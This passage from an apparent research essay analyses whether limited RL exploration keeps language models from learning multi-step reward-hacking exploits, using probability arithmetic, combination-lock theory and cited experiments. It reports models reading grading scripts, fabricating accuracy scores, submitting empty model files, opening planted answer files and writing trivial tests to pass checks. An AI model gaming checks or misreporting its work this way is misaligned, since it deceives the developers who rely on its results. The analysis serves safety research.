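If a strategy needs five independent steps, each with a 1% chance of being sampled, the chance that a single rollout contains all five is 10^(−10). In 10^8 rollouts, the expected number that contain the full strategy is 0.01, so the chance of sampling it at least once is about 1%.

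The last column of the table gives the longest plan with at least one expected hit in a run of DeepSeek's size, if the plan is possible in every rollout.

| Probability of each step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Longest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 22 steps |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 10^-5 | 10^-10 | 6 steps |
| 1% | 10^-4 | 10^-6 | 10^-10 | 10^-20 | 3 steps |
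| 0.1% | 10^-6 | 10^-9 | 10^-15 | 10^-30 | 2 steps |

If each of a plan's m steps has probability q, N rollouts are expected to produce the whole plan Nq^m times. This equals 1 when m = ln N / ln(1/q). Because this length grows with the logarithm of N, larger runs reach only slightly longer plans. Ten times as many rollouts add about three steps if each step has a probability of 50%, one step at 10%, and half a step at 1%.

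Errors in q matter much more, because the formula raises them to the power m. If a developer estimates the probability of each step at 1% and the true figure is 3%, a five-step plan is 243 times as likely as the developer thinks, and a ten-step plan is about 59,000 times as likely.

Measuring the success rate of a single attempt can underestimate q, the chance that the model completes the step at any point in the rollout. A model with a terminal can often try again after a failed command. With 20 independent attempts at 1% each, q is 18%. Five such steps have a joint probability of about 2 × 10^(−4), or about two million times the probability with one attempt per step. The calculation assumes that failed attempts do no lasting damage and that the model keeps trying.

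### The combination lock

A standard example of this problem in reinforcement learning theory is the *combination lock*. An agent makes H choices in a row and earns a reward only if every choice is right. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), an agent that chooses at random needs at least on the order of 2^H attempts, because it learns nothing about the right sequence from an attempt unless every choice is right. For 30 choices, that is about a billion attempts. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a lock with ten actions at each point, which random choices open with probability 10^(−100).

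Whitehead (1991) proved an early result of this kind for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. If all the estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, the agent moves at random until it first reaches the goal. Unlike in the lock, it can undo its mistakes, but if random moves lead away from the goal more often than toward it, the expected search time still grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal. If 55% of the moves that change the distance go the wrong way, adding ten steps to that greatest distance multiplies the expected time by about seven.

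Policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, have the same difficulty. Kakade's *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003) considers a chain of states in which only one sequence of actions reaches the goal in time. Until the agent samples that sequence, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. This is close to the tiny true value, but it doesn't indicate which way to change the policy.

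Misleading rewards make the lock even harder to open. In *PC-PG* (2020), each correct move carried a small penalty, while a wrong move carried none but led to a dead end. PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on, opened a two-step lock but none of the longer ones, because the penalties steered it into the dead ends. With a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, it succeeded about half the time. A model would face a similar obstacle to finding an elaborate exploit if every extra command reduced its reward.

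The exponential time comes from exploring at random, however. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the combination lock to Koenig and Simmons, whose *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993) showed that a simple change to the task's rewards or to the starting estimates makes such problems tractable. Their related paper, *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), gave every action a penalty of 1. The penalty lowers the estimate for each action the agent has tried, so the agent turns to untried ones and reaches the goal within a number of actions proportional to the cube of the number of states. GRPO has no such mechanism, since a group in which every rollout fails doesn't push the policy toward anything new.

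A language model doesn't choose at random either. Whitehead's result applies to an agent without prior knowledge, and he noted that a starting policy based on approximate knowledge of the task can avoid the long search. Pretraining provides such a policy. A model that has seen many test frameworks is far more likely to write a working settings file than a program that picks characters at random is. The worst case is an unreliable guide even in ordinary reinforcement learning. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) observes that practical algorithms often rely on random exploration, although theory predicts that this takes exponentially long in the worst case. The lock is a good analogy for an exploit only when the language model's knowledge doesn't help, as with a password it has never seen.

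### When one decision leads to the other steps

The formula q^m is wrong if the steps tend to occur together. The correct calculation uses the probability of each step given the ones before it:

$$P(S_1,\dots,S_m) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_m \mid S_1,\dots,S_{m-1})$$

Suppose the model decides to exploit the task in one rollout in 10,000. It can complete the plan's five steps only after this decision, and then has a 50% chance of completing each one. The whole plan has a probability of 10^(−4) × 0.5^5, or about 3 × 10^(−6), which gives about 17 expected hits in a run of DeepSeek's size.

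A developer who counts each step separately would find each one in 5 × 10^(−5) of rollouts. Multiplying the five rates gives 3 × 10^(−22), which is too low by a factor of 10^16 because it counts the rare decision five times, although the model makes it only once.

Now suppose the model makes the same decision just as often but lacks the skill to follow it through, so each of the five steps succeeds only 1% of the time. The probability of the whole plan falls to 10^(−14). The decision makes the plan 10,000 times rarer for both models. The five steps make it another 32 times rarer for the skilled model, but 10^10 times rarer for the unskilled one. A lack of skill can therefore reduce the probability of a long plan much more than a lack of inclination does.

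More generally, each rollout may have its own step probability, Q, depending on what the model has decided. If Q is the same for all m steps, the plan's base rate is the average of Q^m, which is at least the mth power of the average Q. But steps can also interfere with each other. A model that edits the tests openly may be less likely to hide anything in its closing message. If two steps never occur in the same rollout, a plan that needs both has zero probability, however common each step is.

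*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an exploit in which several steps followed from one discovery. The task was to prepare data, train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that it never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible scores and submitted an empty file in place of the model. Submitting an empty file makes no sense in an honest attempt, so it is presumably very rare overall, but it was a natural step after that discovery. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already been through reinforcement learning, so the example doesn't show how often a starting policy would do the same.

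### Evidence from repeated games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how one exploit affects the chance of another. They had language models play text games with access to a simulated file system, where they had planted ways to cheat. One game was Wordle, in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word, and one of the files contained the answer. A program recorded an exploit whenever a model opened that file, so nobody had to interpret the transcript to count exploits.

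Roth and colleagues ran 20 sessions with each of gpt-5-codex, claude-sonnet-4.6 and gemini-3.1-pro. Each session had ten games in a row, and the model could remember the earlier ones. These three models often played several games before they first opened the file, but after doing so once they almost always did it again. Their exploit rate after an earlier exploit was substantially higher than their overall rate, although the exact figures appear only in a graph. Two other models, qwen3.6-plus and kimi-k2.5, never used the exploit in this setup.

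Suppose a model plays sessions of ten games, with a 10% chance of cheating in each game until it first cheats and a 95% chance in every game after that. It would cheat in all of the last five games in 36% of sessions. Multiplying the separate cheating rates for those five games would give only 4%, because that calculation ignores how cheating in one game makes cheating in later games more likely.

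The dependence probably arises because a model that has found the file no longer has to search for it. In one transcript, gemini-3.1-pro used a decrypted file to get the answer, then looked into whether the same approach would work again in the next game.

In another experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the file. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt told the model where the file was. At the next level, the model had to list the contents of its home folder, and at the hardest it had to find and decrypt the file among many others. Exploits became less common as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-plus and kimi-k2.5 opened the file in all 30 sessions at the easiest level and in none at any other level. Listing a folder takes one simple command, so these models probably knew how to look but didn't decide to. Thirty sessions without an exploit are compatible with a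 rate of up to about 10%. In a wider set of games, the two models opened hidden solutions in 12% and 1.8% of sessions.

This is evidence about repeating a short exploit within a persistent context. It does not show that a model can complete a long plan of different steps. It is relevant to a single long rollout, where every command also shares a context with earlier ones. But separate training rollouts normally share no memory, so an exploit in one can make an exploit in another more likely only by changing the model's weights.

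### Plans that limited exploration holds back

Limited exploration can stop a model from learning a plan if each step stays unlikely even after the earlier ones and the plan earns no reward until the end. If a plan has five steps, each with a 1% chance, the model needs 10^10 rollouts to complete it once on average, or nearly 1,900 runs of DeepSeek's size. If takeover required about 20 expected completions, as in the fastest experiments, it would take 2 × 10^11 rollouts.

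A developer can test whether the steps stay unlikely by starting rollouts from points where the model has already completed the earlier steps and counting how often it completes the next one. If 460 attempts at a step all fail, the developer can be 99% confident that the step's probability is at most 1%. If all five steps pass this test, the developer can be at least 95% confident that the base rate is at most 10^(−10). The five tests take 2,300 attempts, compared with 30 billion clean rollouts for the direct method.

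Choosing the starting points is the hard part. If the developer edits the files by hand and then starts the model, the model's context won't contain the reasoning that led to the earlier steps. The test may then leave out the decision that makes the next step likely, much as EleutherAI's openings left out the most common route to an exploit.

Rewarding partial progress lets training make each step common before the model needs the next one. At 20 expected hits per step, learning five steps one at a time, each with a 1% chance, would take about 10,000 rollouts instead of 2 × 10^11. Whitehead found that even occasional feedback on individual actions reduces the search time from exponential to at most linear in the number of states. Training on progressively longer tasks can have a similar effect. *TorsionNet* (2020) calculates that random exploration needs on the order of 2^T samples to open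 a lock of length T directly, but only about T^3 if the agent first learns all the shorter locks in order.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-step exploit in an experiment that rewarded both steps. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. The result shows that training can produce an exploit whose steps depend on each other, but not that training can find a long sequence with no reward along the way.

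### Short exploits and increasing skill

Limited exploration does little to prevent short exploits, and some of them take less work than the real task. In one of Thaman's tasks, the honest solution required searching a large log file and took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a file with the answers and copied them in two calls.

A long task can therefore make an exploit more likely even though a long plan is less likely to succeed. If a model has a 1% chance of exploiting each of five independent stages, the chance of at least one exploit is 4.9%, while the chance of exploiting all five is 10^(−10). When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates were low for one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task, which is the first whose result the model can't check for itself, so the number of opportunities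 isn't the only cause.

Making tasks harder to solve honestly has a similar effect. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, which raised the median number of tool calls in successful honest solutions from 12 to 23 but left the available exploits unchanged. The measured exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The overall pattern was clear, although the samples were too small to establish an increase for the models that started near zero.

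A plan that is out of reach at the start of training may become reachable later, because ordinary training can improve the skills it needs. Reading unfamiliar code, using a terminal and recovering from failed commands help with both honest programming and tampering with a reward program. If training raises the success rate of each step in a five-step plan from 1% to 10%, the plan becomes 100,000 times as likely, even if the plan itself is never rewarded.

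Limited exploration can also keep a model from learning the behavior its developers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in AI Safety Gridworlds, small simulated environments for studying unsafe behavior, and found that reinforcement learning did not correct reward hacking. The models were already competent enough to earn reward from a flawed strategy, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one.
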